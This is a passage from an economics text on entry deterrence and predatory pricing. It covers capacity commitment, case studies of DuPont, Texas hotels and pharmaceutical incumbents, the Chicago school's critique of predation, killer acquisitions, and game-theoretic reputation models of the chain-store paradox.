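Growing demand is a more ordinary reason that idle capacity can deter entry. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) studies this in a two-period model. Capacity that would stay idle this year, even after entry, may be worth running next year when the market is larger, and an entrant that intends to stay has to take that into account. Judge Learned Hand reasoned along similar lines in 1945, when he ruled against Alcoa, for decades the only American producer of new aluminum, partly because it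 had kept expanding ahead of demand. But a firm with no interest in deterring anyone would also build early in a growing market if plants took a long time to build or if larger plants were cheaper per unit.

### When the incumbent should invest less

Capacity deters entrants because it makes the incumbent a tougher competitor after entry, but some investments make it a softer one. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified both kinds in their 1984 paper *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. An investment makes the incumbent tough if it lowers the profit an entrant can expect, and soft if it raises that profit. To deter entry, the incumbent should invest more than it otherwise would in whatever makes it tough and less in whatever makes it soft.

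Slides for Glenn Ellison's course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, give three examples of how an incumbent tries to keep a rival out. It overinvests in cutting its own costs. It holds back on advertising that enlarges the whole market, since an entrant would share the benefit. It also avoids making its product very different from an entrant's, because competition is stronger between similar products.

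An incumbent can gain by not investing, even when the investment is free. Suppose that neither firm can commit to an output, entry costs 300, and the constant in the demand formula is 100 if the incumbent advertises, which costs it nothing, and 90 if it does not. If the incumbent advertises, each firm would earn 400 after entry, so the rival enters. If it does not advertise, the rival would earn only about 278 and stays out. The incumbent then earns 625 as a monopolist, more than the 400 it would earn by advertising and sharing the larger market.

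If the incumbent expects to accommodate the rival, whether it should commit to being tough depends on how the rival will respond. A rival that chooses quantities usually cuts its output when the incumbent expands, but one that chooses prices usually matches the incumbent's price cuts, so toughness starts a price war that hurts both firms.

| | Rival backs off when the incumbent is tough | Rival fights back when the incumbent is tough |
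|---|---|---|
| Investment makes the incumbent tough | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("puppy dog") |
| Investment makes the incumbent soft | Invest less ("lean and hungry") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

The incumbent that commits to 30 units and lets the entrant make 15 is a top dog. A puppy dog keeps its plant small so that the entrant doesn't expect low prices and has no reason to charge them itself. A fat cat might spend heavily to win loyal customers. It then has more to lose from a price cut, because its loyal customers would pay less too, so it competes less for new customers and the entrant can also charge more.

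Von Ungern-Sternberg (1999), in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, objected that this classification assumes the investment has no direct effect on how the rival responds. Advertising that changes what buyers think of both products breaks that assumption, and knowing whether rivals back off or fight back is then not enough to determine whether to invest more or less. The rule for deterrence is more robust because it depends only on whether the investment raises or lowers the entrant's profit.

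### Titanium dioxide and other chemicals

The best-known case of capacity commitment is DuPont's expansion in titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. Teaching slides from the University of Ferrara, *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, put DuPont's market share at 34 percent, ahead of National Lead's 23 percent, in an industry with a capacity of 770,000 tons. Only DuPont could use a continuous chloride process on cheap, low-grade ore, and two thirds of its capacity used that process. In the early 1970s it began building a plant about twice the normal size.

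Pankaj Ghemawat studied the episode in 1984 and mainly concluded that DuPont, as the lowest-cost producer, had preempted its competitors' expansion by adding capacity, according to Conlin and Kadiyali's *Entry Deterring Capacity in the Texas Lodging Industry* (2004). In *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, Rosenbaum used the industry's market and cost data to show that DuPont's cost advantage was large enough to make the strategy feasible. By expanding, DuPont could have kept the price low enough to prevent its rivals from growing.

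Even if expanding could deter DuPont's rivals, that does not show that DuPont expanded for that reason. A firm with the lowest costs in a growing market would expand anyway, and its rivals would lose market share even if it ignored them. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition agency, brought a case against DuPont over the expansion. It dismissed the case in 1980, finding the new capacity consistent with DuPont's lower costs and its forecasts of demand. It would help to know how much profit DuPont expected from the plant if its rivals had expanded regardless. If the plant was worth building even then, DuPont did not sacrifice profit to deter them.

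Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, looked for the same behavior in 38 chemical products. He estimated what led incumbents and entrants to build plants, and also examined particular cases. Incumbents rarely built excess capacity to deter entry, and generally invested in much the same way as entrants. DuPont therefore looks unusual, even within the chemical industry.

In a companion article, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Lieberman found that incumbents in concentrated industries did invest faster after a newcomer arrived, but invested less when another incumbent expanded. He found no such difference in less concentrated industries. Expansion after entry comes too late to keep that entrant out, though it may limit the entrant's growth or discourage the next one.

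Tests that look for idle capacity are tests of Spence's theory, not Dixit's, because in Dixit's model the incumbent that deters entry runs its plant at full capacity. The incumbent with 36 units of capacity would be using all of them, even though it built six only to keep a rival out. Lieberman's comparison of incumbents' and entrants' investment is more informative than a count of idle plants because it does not require the extra capacity to be unused.

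Idle capacity can also deter entry even when firms did not build it for that purpose. Conlin and Kadiyali describe a 1986 study of 26 American industries by Robert Masson and Joseph Shaanan, who found less entry where idle capacity was high but no significant link between idle capacity and concentration. If firms had built idle capacity to deter entry, one would expect more of it in concentrated industries, where a few large firms had the most to protect. Masson and Shaanan concluded that there was no evidence that firms had built it strategically.

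### Empty hotel rooms in Texas

Conlin and Kadiyali applied that reasoning to hotels, which suit the test because empty rooms are easy to count and a hotel cannot move to another town. Their data cover 3,830 Texas properties from 1991 to 1997, with about 42 percent of rooms empty on average. Empty rooms alone are weak evidence of deterrence, since hotels also build for busy weekends and future growth. Conlin and Kadiyali therefore asked whether the firms with the most to gain from deterrence had more empty rooms.

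They first compared markets using the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration on a scale from near 0 to 10,000 for a single firm. With each county treated as a market, a 1,000-point increase in the index was associated with slightly less than half a percentage point more idle capacity. The relationship was positive under all four of their market definitions and statistically significant under three. They then compared firms within the same market and year, controlling for brand. A firm whose share of the county's rooms was 10 percentage points higher had 1.15 percentage points more of its own rooms empty.

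The effects are small, and the second depends on the adjustment for brand and for newly opened hotels. In the unadjusted county data, firms with an above-average share had an empty-room rate 3.6 percentage points below the market average. Conlin and Kadiyali attribute this largely to independent hotels, which tend to be small and had 52 percent of their rooms empty, compared with 38 percent for branded ones. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result comes from a statistical model and does not appear in the raw figures.

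Conlin and Kadiyali think deterrence is the most likely explanation but say they cannot rule out others. Large firms may expect more growth or face more variable demand. They may also have colluded more than they expected to when they built, which kept prices high and rooms empty. Small hotels in concentrated markets may have closed because there were too many rooms, in which case idle capacity caused the concentration.

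Wilson (2010), in *Branding and Spatial Preemption*, studied branded hotels in Texas and found that large lodging companies did not deter entry by competitors, if they were trying to. New entrants owned most of the new properties, and the number of rooms in the state rose from about 227,000 to 256,000. Wilson attributes the lack of deterrence to customers' strong preferences for particular brands. Because of these preferences, a chain that fills a town with its own hotels still leaves room for a rival whose customers prefer a different brand.

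### Drugs about to lose their patents

The hotel study had to infer motive from who held the empty rooms, whereas Ellison and Ellison (2011), in *Strategic Entry Deterrence and the Behavior of Pharmaceutical Incumbents Prior to Patent Expiration*, looked for a pattern that ordinary business would not produce. In the numerical market, the incumbent's best capacity is 30 when entry is very expensive, rises to 40 as entry becomes easier, and returns to 30 once deterrence is impossible. Similarly, an incumbent doesn't need to deter entry in a small market and can't in a large one, so any distortion should appear in medium-sized markets. If investment would otherwise rise or fall steadily with market size, a bump or dip in the middle suggests a deterrence motive.

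Ellison and Ellison tested this on 63 drugs that lost patent protection in the United States between 1986 and 1992. They divided the drugs into five groups by revenue before expiry, their measure of market size. Their main case was "detail" advertising, in which sales representatives visit doctors. These visits also benefit makers of generic copies, because pharmacists often substitute a generic for the brand the doctor prescribed. Incumbents that wanted to deter generic entry should therefore have advertised less, to make the market less attractive.

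| Average yearly revenue | Drugs facing generic entry within three years | Minutes of sales visits per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9 million | 0% | 5.1 |
| $7.6 million | 43% | 1.3 |
| $22.2 million | 86% | 5.5 |
| $52.3 million | 80% | 8.4 |
| $127.4 million | 92% | 4.2 |

The dip occurs where the theory predicts, among drugs for which generic entry was uncertain. Advertising in medical journals was also lowest in that group, at 0.5 percent of revenue. Most of these companies also cut back as expiry approached. Of the nine drugs in the group promoted through sales visits, only one had more visits, relative to revenue, in its last year of protection than in the two years before. In the other groups, between a third and a half did.

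The statistical support is weak. Two tests of whether the dip in sales visits could be due to chance gave probabilities of about 5 percent and about 20 percent. The change in the final year was not significant on either test. Ellison and Ellison also examined prices and the number of forms in which each drug was sold, such as tablets of different strengths, and found no convincing sign of deterrence. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance.

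They also explain how the dip could arise without any attempt to deter entry. Companies may spend less on advertising as generic competition becomes likelier, because they will keep less of the benefit, and then spend more on the most popular drugs, because only those are worth promoting to general practitioners.

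## The Chicago argument that predatory pricing does not pay

Once a rival has entered and sunk its costs, the incumbent can either accommodate it or try to make it leave. In the traditional account, a large firm sold below cost until its smaller competitors gave up, and then raised its price. From the 1950s, economists and lawyers connected with the University of Chicago argued that this strategy would usually lose money, so sensible firms would seldom try it.

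Aaron Director, who taught price theory at the University of Chicago's law school, predicted from logic that Standard Oil, the refining company that the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911, had never systematically used predatory pricing. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, says he doubted this, then checked the trial record and found little or no evidence of the practice. Dalton and Esposito (2007) have since re-examined the record in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, but McGee's few pages of theory had more influence than his reading of the case. Robert Bork built on that theory in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), as did Frank Easterbrook, later a federal judge, in *Predatory Strategies and Counterstrategies* (1981). Giocoli (2022), in *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation*, traces the argument from Director's teaching to the Supreme Court, which had fully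 accepted it by 1993.

### What a price war costs

In the numerical example, two firms that share the market each make 20 units, sell them at 60 and earn 400 per period. Suppose they rent their plants by the period, so every unit costs 40 and a firm that stops producing has no further costs. The incumbent now forces the price down to 35, at which buyers want 65 units. If the rival goes on selling 20, the incumbent must supply the other 45 at a loss of 5 each, or 225 in all. It could have earned 400 by accommodating the rival, so it gives up 625 a period. If the rival leaves, the incumbent earns 900 instead of 400, so monopoly adds 500 a period.

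The incumbent recoups its losses only after the price war, so the later profits must be discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sum due next period is worth 90 percent of the same sum today. After a one-period war, the first two periods of monopoly are worth 450 and 405, which together exceed the 625 sacrificed. A longer war costs more and postpones the monopoly.

| Length of war | Sacrifice | Gain if entrants return after five periods | Gain if nobody ever returns |
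|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 625 | 1,843 | 4,500 |
| 2 periods | 1,188 | 1,659 | 4,050 |
| 3 periods | 1,694 | 1,493 | 3,645 |
| 5 periods | 2,559 | 1,209 | 2,952 |
| 6 periods | 2,928 | 1,088 | 2,657 |

A three-period price war loses money if entrants return after five periods. If they returned after six, the gain would be 1,708 and the war would barely be profitable. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't rule out predation, and the Chicago writers also had to show that wars would be long or that the monopoly after them would be short.

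Even if the later profits exceeded the initial losses, that would not prove predation. Kaplow (2024) points out that the logic of recoupment applies to any costly conduct, including conduct that is good for competition. For example, a firm that spends 625 on research also needs to earn it back.

During the war, at a price of 35, buyers are better off by about 1,313 a period than when the two firms share the market. Under monopoly they are worse off by 350 a period. After a one-period war, they lose overall only if the monopoly lasts at least six periods. After a three-period war, they gain overall even if the monopoly is permanent. McGee made a similar point about Standard Oil, whose customers would at least have had a spell of cheap oil if it had won its monopoly through price wars instead of mergers. In this market, short wars harm buyers most and are the most profitable for the incumbent.

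### The larger firm loses more

McGee's first objection to predation is that a firm can push the price down only by selling more, so it has to serve the customers it takes from its rivals. A firm with 75 percent of the market sells three times as much as all its competitors together, so if everyone's unit costs are the same, it loses about three times as much. In the price war in the numerical example, the incumbent loses 225 and the rival 100. The incumbent also needs enough capacity to raise its output from 20 units to 45.

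These losses are measured from zero profit, but the rival also gives up the 400 it was earning. Compared with sharing the market, the price war costs the incumbent 625 and the rival 500, a much smaller difference.

McGee also assumes that the incumbent charges everyone in the market the same low price. Suppose it can offer 35 only to the rival's customers, who buy 20 units, and keep charging its own customers 60. If the rival matches the offer, it loses 100 and the incumbent loses nothing. If not, the incumbent supplies those 20 units at a loss of 100. The incumbent therefore loses at most 100 a period, ignoring any extra units those customers buy at the lower price. A three-period war then costs it at most 271, which it more than recovers in a single period of monopoly afterward. This works only if the incumbent can identify the rival's customers and stop them from reselling.

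Firms that negotiate with a few large buyers can often do both. Pietro Crocioni and Liliane Giardino-Karlinger, writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022), describe the European Commission's case against the chip company Qualcomm over its response to Icera, a British start-up. The Commission found that Qualcomm sold advanced chips for mobile internet devices below cost to just two customers, Huawei and ZTE, between 2009 and 2011. Its losses were fairly small because these chips were a minor part of its business. Icera had planned to use sales of such chips to move into the much larger market for smartphone chips, where Qualcomm had far more profit to protect. Giardino-Karlinger worked on the case for the Commission, so this is partly a prosecutor's account, but it shows how a dominant firm could avoid the disproportionate losses that McGee expected.

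Bork recognized that a firm could harm a rival without expanding output. According to Giocoli, he considered predatory pricing the least likely kind of predation and accepted that a firm might occasionally exclude a competitor by disrupting its distribution. Disrupting distribution is a form of raising rivals' costs, and McGee's calculations do not apply to it.

### How long the rival can hold out

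A rival that rents its plant can close until the price war is over. The incumbent must then supply all 65 units, which raises its sacrifice from 625 to 725, and the rival reopens as soon as the price rises. A rival that owns a plant with no other use keeps producing at a price of 35, since its running cost is only 10 a unit. McGee observed that at prices like this a war "might go on for years". To make this rival stop producing, the incumbent would have to push the price down to about 10 and sell 70 units at a loss of 30 each. It would sacrifice 2,500 a period and need eight periods of monopoly to recoup the sacrifice from a one-period war.

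The rival can also borrow. Lester Telser and George Stigler developed this point in the 1960s. Many later writers credit it to McGee, but Giocoli notes that it does not appear in the 1958 article. In the numerical example, surviving a three-period war at 35 costs the rival 271, and sharing the market afterward is worth 2,916, so a lender who knew these figures would advance the money. Giocoli calls unlimited borrowing an idealization, and argues that those who rely on it should show either that real capital markets come close to it or that their conclusion holds without it.

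Easterbrook added that customers could help the rival survive. Buyers as a group gain 350 a period if it does, which over a few periods more than covers the rival's losses. They could sign long-term contracts with it at a price between the war price and the monopoly price. In his comments in Salop's *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis* (1981), a Federal Trade Commission conference volume, he cites a case against the chemical producer Kerr-McGee in which customers gave the intended victim "stay-alive" orders at prices above the alleged predator's. He also describes Empire Gas, which repeatedly cut its prices far below cost. Its competitors waited, and took back their old market shares whenever it tried to recover its losses.

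Such contracts are easier to arrange when there are few buyers. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan point out in *Predatory Pricing* that each customer would prefer the others to support the rival. A small buyer that pays 60 instead of 35 loses 25 on each unit, and its order barely affects whether the rival survives. The incumbent can also sign up customers first, and needs only enough of them to make the rival unviable. It can usually outbid the rival too, since it has more to lose from competition than the rival has to gain.

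*Are Public Enterprises the Only Credible Predators?* discusses a more elaborate defense, in which the victim sells the predator's shares short, betting that their price will fall, and so profits from the predator's sacrifice. This requires the predator to have traded shares and the victim to know about the campaign before other investors do.

### What remains after the rival fails

McGee argued that bankrupting a rival would not rid the monopolist of the rival's plant, since some "opportunist" would bring it back into use once the price rose. A buyer that got the plant cheaply might be a stronger competitor than the original owner. New firms could also enter, and McGee called entry "the nemesis of monopoly". He thought monopolization would generally fail unless newcomers needed some special qualification or a long time to build.

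This argument is stronger for a refinery than for an airline. Bolton and colleagues observe that a failed airline's planes can go to any route in the world, so their buyer may not restore competition on the route the airline left. The airline's reputation loses much of its value when it stops flying, and travelers who lost their tickets or frequent-flyer miles may hesitate to try another newcomer. An investor who has just watched one entrant fail may also expect the incumbent to fight the next. Predation can also succeed without closing the rival if it stops the rival from expanding, and then there is no plant for sale.

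The incumbent is also likely to outbid other buyers for a failed rival's plant. A buyer who expects to share the market peacefully would pay up to 4,000 for the rival's place in it, the present value of 400 a period starting now. The incumbent would pay up to 5,000, because it would gain 500 a period. If the incumbent is free to buy the surviving plant, the plant may strengthen its monopoly.

### Buying the rival instead

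McGee's main objection was that a firm able to buy its rival had no reason to fight it. A merger brings monopoly profits at once and spares both firms the losses of a price war. In the numerical example, any purchase price between 4,000 and 5,000 would leave both firms better off than sharing the market. McGee concluded that purchase was "both cheaper and more reliable" than predation.

Buying the rival maximizes the two firms' combined profit, but the incumbent cares about its own share. If the rival expects peace and demands at least 4,000, the incumbent gains at most 1,000 from the purchase. A one-period war that created a permanent monopoly would bring in 4,500 and cost 625, for a net gain of 3,875. Even a four-period war would be slightly more profitable than the cheapest purchase. McGee's comparison avoids this problem because he assumes that the rivals come from a competitive industry,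 where a firm earns only an ordinary return and sells for about the value of its assets, much less than a profitable rival would cost.

The price the rival will accept also depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. A rival that believes it would lose a price war should settle for far less than 4,000. Basil Yamey argued in 1972 that cutting prices, or threatening to, could therefore be a bargaining tactic before a purchase. Bolton and colleagues give the example of American Tobacco, which secretly controlled supposedly independent firms and had them charge low prices in its competitors' territory to make those competitors sell out cheaply.

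McGee had considered the possibility that predation lets a firm buy its rivals for less. He replied that a low price that "clearly will not be permanent" should hardly reduce the long-run value of a sound business, whose owners could close temporarily and wait. He suggested that skeptics examine what alleged predators had paid for their rivals. Malcolm Burns later did so for American Tobacco and found that predation had lowered the price of its acquisitions. If he is right, a firm can combine price wars with acquisitions, and many mergers do not show that there was no predation.

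McGee acknowledged that his comparison also holds only where the law permits the purchase. Competition authorities can now block a dominant firm from buying its main rival. But Bolton and colleagues explain that American law may allow the purchase of a failing company when a genuine search has found no less harmful buyer. A price war can turn a healthy rival into a failing one. The authorities may not learn why it is failing, since both firms want the sale and the contract will probably require the victim to give up any legal claims.

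Buying rivals can also attract more of them. McGee expected shrewd investors to buy bankrupt plants to resell to the monopolist, and they might also build new plants for that purpose. If the incumbent paid 4,000 for one rival and 4,000 for a second that appeared a period later, the two would cost 7,600 in present value, while the monopoly is worth only 5,000 more than sharing the market with the first rival. Fighting also costs the incumbent money, but it does not reward entry.

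### Killer acquisitions

An incumbent can buy a potential competitor before its product reaches the market instead of paying for an established one later. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied cases in which a drug company buys a potential competitor's project and then abandons it. Their leading example is Questcor, which had a monopoly with Acthar, a drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

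A company might abandon a purchased drug because the drug doesn't work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore followed more than 16,000 projects from more than 4,000 companies, before and after any sale. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to show continued development than projects bought by companies without an overlap. Before the purchase, the two groups had similar development rates.

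The drop was concentrated where the buyer had the most to protect, in markets with few competing drugs and where the patent on its own drug had years left. Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. Buyers were not just choosing the best of several projects, because the result held for target companies with only one drug. They also did not seem to be buying the targets for their staff, since only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer.

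Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They inferred motive from what happened to the drugs, but a buyer might have intended to develop a project and lost interest only later. The size of the deals suggests that at least some buyers planned the terminations in advance. Purchases of overlapping projects, unlike other purchases, clustered just below the value at which American law required companies to notify the authorities, and the deals in that cluster had especially high termination rates.

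These findings support McGee's view that a firm may prefer buying a rival to fighting it. They give less support to the conclusion that exclusion by a single dominant firm is rarely a problem, because buying and closing a rival also removes competition, without giving customers the low prices of a price war. The overall effect on welfare is uncertain, since the prospect of a sale to an incumbent may encourage start-ups to take on projects they would otherwise not attempt, but may also steer them toward drugs that an incumbent would pay to suppress.

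### What each side has to know

The Chicago writers concluded from these premises that a rival should not believe a threat of predation. Easterbrook doubted that a firm could credibly threaten to hurt itself badly in order to hurt someone else less. The numerical example gives this some support. Even if the incumbent would win a permanent monopoly, a price war of more than five periods costs it more than it gains. The rival loses only 100 a period during the war and can expect to earn 400 a period afterwards, so it would do better to endure a war of up to 15 periods than to leave at the start. If both firms know this, the rival can expect to outlast the incumbent, and the incumbent should never start the war.

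But the incumbent's past losses are sunk, so they should not affect whether it continues. After five periods of war, it would still pay 625 for one more if it thought the rival was about to give up, because permanent monopoly would then be worth 4,500. Each firm's willingness to continue depends on when it expects the other to stop, which the profit figures alone do not determine.

Salop points out that the theory assumes entrants know exactly what profits and competition to expect. Several of the rival's defenses depend on such knowledge. A lender has to know that the borrower is losing money because of a price war and not bad management. Customers will sign contracts at a higher price only if they realize that the low one is temporary. An owner who refuses to sell cheaply must also be sure of this, but a price of 35 might come from an incumbent whose costs have fallen to 20 and who could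 charge it indefinitely. Bolton and colleagues add that if everyone had this information, the rival would hardly need elaborate defenses, because it and its lenders would recognize that the price cut was temporary and wait for it to end.

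## Reputation: fighting one rival to discourage the next

The Chicago argument compares the cost of a price war with the incumbent's gain when one particular rival leaves. An incumbent with shops in many towns, or one that expects new rivals every few years, may have another reason to fight. Bolton and colleagues define reputation effect predation as a price cut in one market that leads rivals to expect cuts in the firm's other markets, or in the same market later. Such a fight can lose money in the first market and still be profitable overall. It need not drive the rival out of business, since later entrants will stay away if they expect to earn less than they could elsewhere. McGee's point that a failed rival's plant survives therefore matters less here.

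### Selten's chain store

It is hard to explain why a rational entrant should infer anything about one town from a fight in another. Reinhard Selten, who had introduced subgame perfection, posed this problem in *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1974), published in a journal in 1978. In his example, a chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. One town at a time, a local merchant decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing everything that happened in earlier towns.

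| Merchant's move | Chain's reply | Chain's payoff | Merchant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | None needed | 5 | 1 |
| Enter | Accommodate | 2 | 2 |
| Enter | Fight | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it would earn 2 by accommodating rather than 0 by fighting, and the merchant enters. In the nineteenth, fighting would lower the chain's payoff by 2 and could not change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All 20 merchants enter, and the chain earns 40.

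Selten accepted this logic but did not expect people to follow it. Suppose the chain plans to fight in the first 17 towns and accommodate in the last three. If this deters all 17 merchants, the chain earns 91. If ten of them enter and it fights them all, it still earns 41. The abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* calls the conflict between plausible behavior and game theory a "disturbing disagreement". Selten's explanation was that people decide by routine and imagination as well as by reasoning, so a manager could understand the backward induction and still choose to fight.

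Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, analyzed this game by putting a probability on every later choice, as described earlier. If the last merchant sees some chance of a fight, entry is worth less to him. If the merchant before him thinks a fight is more likely, entry is worth even less to that merchant, and these doubts may grow with each earlier merchant until most stay out. But Rosenthal let each merchant form his own estimate and did not derive how a fight in one town should change the estimate in the next.

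### A small chance that the incumbent is tough

Two articles in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* supplied this connection. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed that the incumbent knows its own payoffs but entrants are not quite sure of them. The incumbent is probably ordinary and loses by fighting, but there is a small chance that it is tough, meaning that it gains from fighting and always fights.

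They simplified the payoffs by measuring an entrant's gains and losses against what it gets by staying out. An entrant gains b if the incumbent accommodates it and loses 1 − b if the incumbent fights, where b is between 0 and 1. It therefore enters if it thinks the chance of a fight is less than b. In Selten's game, the merchant can gain 1 or lose 1, so b is 0.5. In Rasmusen's entry game, b is 0.8, which is the 80 percent threshold found earlier.

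If the incumbent ever accommodates, everyone learns that it is ordinary. Selten's backward induction then applies to the remaining markets, so every later entrant comes in. If it fights, entrants update the probability that it is tough using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Since a tough incumbent is certain to fight, the new probability is the old one divided by the overall probability of a fight. Seeing a fight therefore doubles the probability if entrants had thought a fight was 50 percent likely, and leaves it unchanged if they had been certain of one.

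The equilibrium again comes from working backward, here with b at 0.5. In the last market, an ordinary incumbent accommodates, so the entrant stays out only if it believes the chance that the incumbent is tough is above 0.5. With two markets left and a belief below 0.5, an ordinary incumbent would like to fight to deter the last entrant. But if it always fought, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. So it fights just often enough that a fight raises the belief to exactly 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight must then be twice the current belief. The entrant with two markets left stays out if that chance is above 0.5, so it stays out if its belief is above 0.25.

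The same argument gives a threshold of 0.125 with three markets left, and the threshold halves with each additional market. In general, if the incumbent has never accommodated entry and n markets are left, including the entrant's own, the entrant stays out if it believes the chance that the incumbent is tough exceeds b to the power n.

### The equilibrium in twenty towns

Suppose the merchants in Selten's game start with a belief of 1 percent. With seven towns left, the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8 percent, and with six left, it is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. The first 14 merchants therefore stay out and the fifteenth enters.

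In each of the first 13 towns, the chain would certainly fight an entrant even if it were ordinary. In the fourteenth, the chance of a fight is 64 percent, which is still enough to deter the merchant. Since nobody enters, nobody learns about the chain, and the belief remains at 1 percent.

The fifteenth merchant enters because the chance of a fight has dropped to 32 percent. If the chain accommodates him, the last five merchants enter too. If it fights, the belief rises to 1/32, which is exactly the sixteenth merchant's threshold. He is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and he stays out with probability two thirds. If he stays out, the belief remains at 1/32 while the threshold doubles, so the seventeenth merchant enters. Each further fight raises the belief again, but an ordinary chain always accommodates in the last town.

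These random choices are mixed strategies, in which each side's odds make the other indifferent between its options. Fighting lowers the chain's payoff by 2, and a town with no rival is worth 3 more to it than a shared one, so a two-thirds chance that the next merchant stays out exactly offsets the loss. An ordinary chain would always fight if merchants stayed out more often than that after a fight, and fights would no longer be evidence of toughness. If they stayed out less often, it would never fight, so a single fight would prove that the chain was tough.

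An ordinary chain can expect to earn 82 in this equilibrium, with 5 from each of the first 14 towns and an average of 2 from each of the last six. That is more than twice the 40 it earns if the merchants are certain it is ordinary. A court or an economist would find no price war during the long period when the chain's reputation is most valuable.

The number of merchants deterred, out of 20, depends heavily on b:

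| Initial chance that the chain is tough | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19 | 17 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 12 | 1 | 0 |

When entry is attractive and a fight is only a small setback, as in the last column, a 1 percent suspicion deters no merchants unless the chain has at least 21 towns. A chain with 100 such towns would keep out the first 80 merchants, so a reputation is worth much more to a firm with many markets to protect.

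### Fighting without a taste for it

Kreps and Wilson assume that a tough incumbent gains from each fight, which a follower of McGee might think assumes what they need to prove. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) assume instead that an incumbent that considers its profits always loses by fighting in a single market. Entrants suspect only that the incumbent might ignore its profits and follow a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that entrants might suspect this because the incumbent may have committed itself in advance, may be playing a larger game that entrants cannot see, or may have managers whose group decisions cannot be explained by a single goal.

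In their model, incumbents also differ in how much a fight costs them, and entrants differ in what else they could do with their money. An incumbent fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which is higher when more markets remain. Some entrants have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they expect a fight, so price wars do occur early on.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how many times entrants will challenge an incumbent that always fights. Suppose an entrant earns nothing if the incumbent fights, and staying out is always worth at least three quarters of what it would earn if accommodated. It will enter only if it thinks the chance of a fight is 25 percent or less, so every fight at least quadruples the probability entrants assign to the incumbent being one that always fights. If that probability starts at about one in a thousand, there can be at most four entries, however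 many markets there are. If it starts at one in a million, there can be at most nine.

Deterrence can work even on an entrant that knows the incumbent is ordinary. Suppose two entrants remain and the first knows the incumbent is ordinary. The second may also know, or may think the incumbent is as likely as not to be tough, and the incumbent can't tell which. In Milgrom and Roberts's example, fighting the first entrant costs the incumbent 0.2 and gives it an even chance of keeping the second out, which would be worth 1. Fighting would therefore gain the incumbent 0.3 on average, so the first entrant stays out. Selten's argument requires common knowledge, which few real markets can have. Everyone must know the incumbent's payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on without end.

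In Dixit's model, a plant deters entry only if the incumbent would run it at full capacity after entry. Kreps and Wilson observe that an incumbent facing repeated entry needs only enough capacity to make a fight possible, and perhaps to make entrants think fighting might be profitable. Idle capacity might therefore help deter a series of entrants even if it could not deter a single one.

### Which odd types can entrants imagine?

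The result depends on which unusual types of incumbent the entrants consider possible. If the only such type always shares the market, a fight proves that the incumbent is ordinary and everyone enters from then on, so an ordinary incumbent has no reason to fight. If entrants also think the incumbent might be a type that always fights, the possibility of a sharing type weakens the result much less, because, as Milgrom and Roberts show, it only encourages somebody to test the incumbent early.

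Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly enough, and they saw nothing in game theory to guide the choice. They also had to exclude some strange equilibria, including one in which even a tough incumbent accommodates the first of two entrants because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They ruled it out by requiring that a fight never lower the entrants' estimate of the chance that the incumbent is tough.

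This seriously limits the theory's use for predicting behavior in a particular industry, since nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand suspicion. It matters less when the theory is used to answer the Chicago argument. That answer requires only that investors not completely dismiss the possibility that an incumbent always fights, which is one of the first possibilities a nervous investor would consider.

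### Entrants with their own reputations

Kreps and Wilson also consider a case in which the entrant, too, has a reputation to protect. A single entrant meets the same incumbent repeatedly and may be tough, meaning that it profits from entry even if the incumbent fights. An ordinary entrant then has a reason to endure price wars, because leaving would reveal that it is not tough. Each firm keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, and both lose money in the meantime.

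In a version Kreps and Wilson solve, the firms can act at any moment, and which one gives up depends on how likely each thinks the other is to be tough. With Selten's payoffs, if each firm puts that chance at 1 percent, the entrant backs down immediately with a probability of about 78 percent. If the incumbent instead thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the entrant is tough, it is the incumbent that may back down immediately, with a probability of about 68 percent. If neither backs down at the start, a war follows, with an even chance of lasting more than a third of the available time. Milgrom and Roberts thought this version came close to the price wars between Folger's and Maxwell House coffee.

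An entrant that will appear only once has little reason to take losses to build a reputation. An incumbent's history of fighting should therefore protect it most against a succession of small newcomers, and less against another large firm that competes with it in many markets.

### Who sees the fight, and when the game ends

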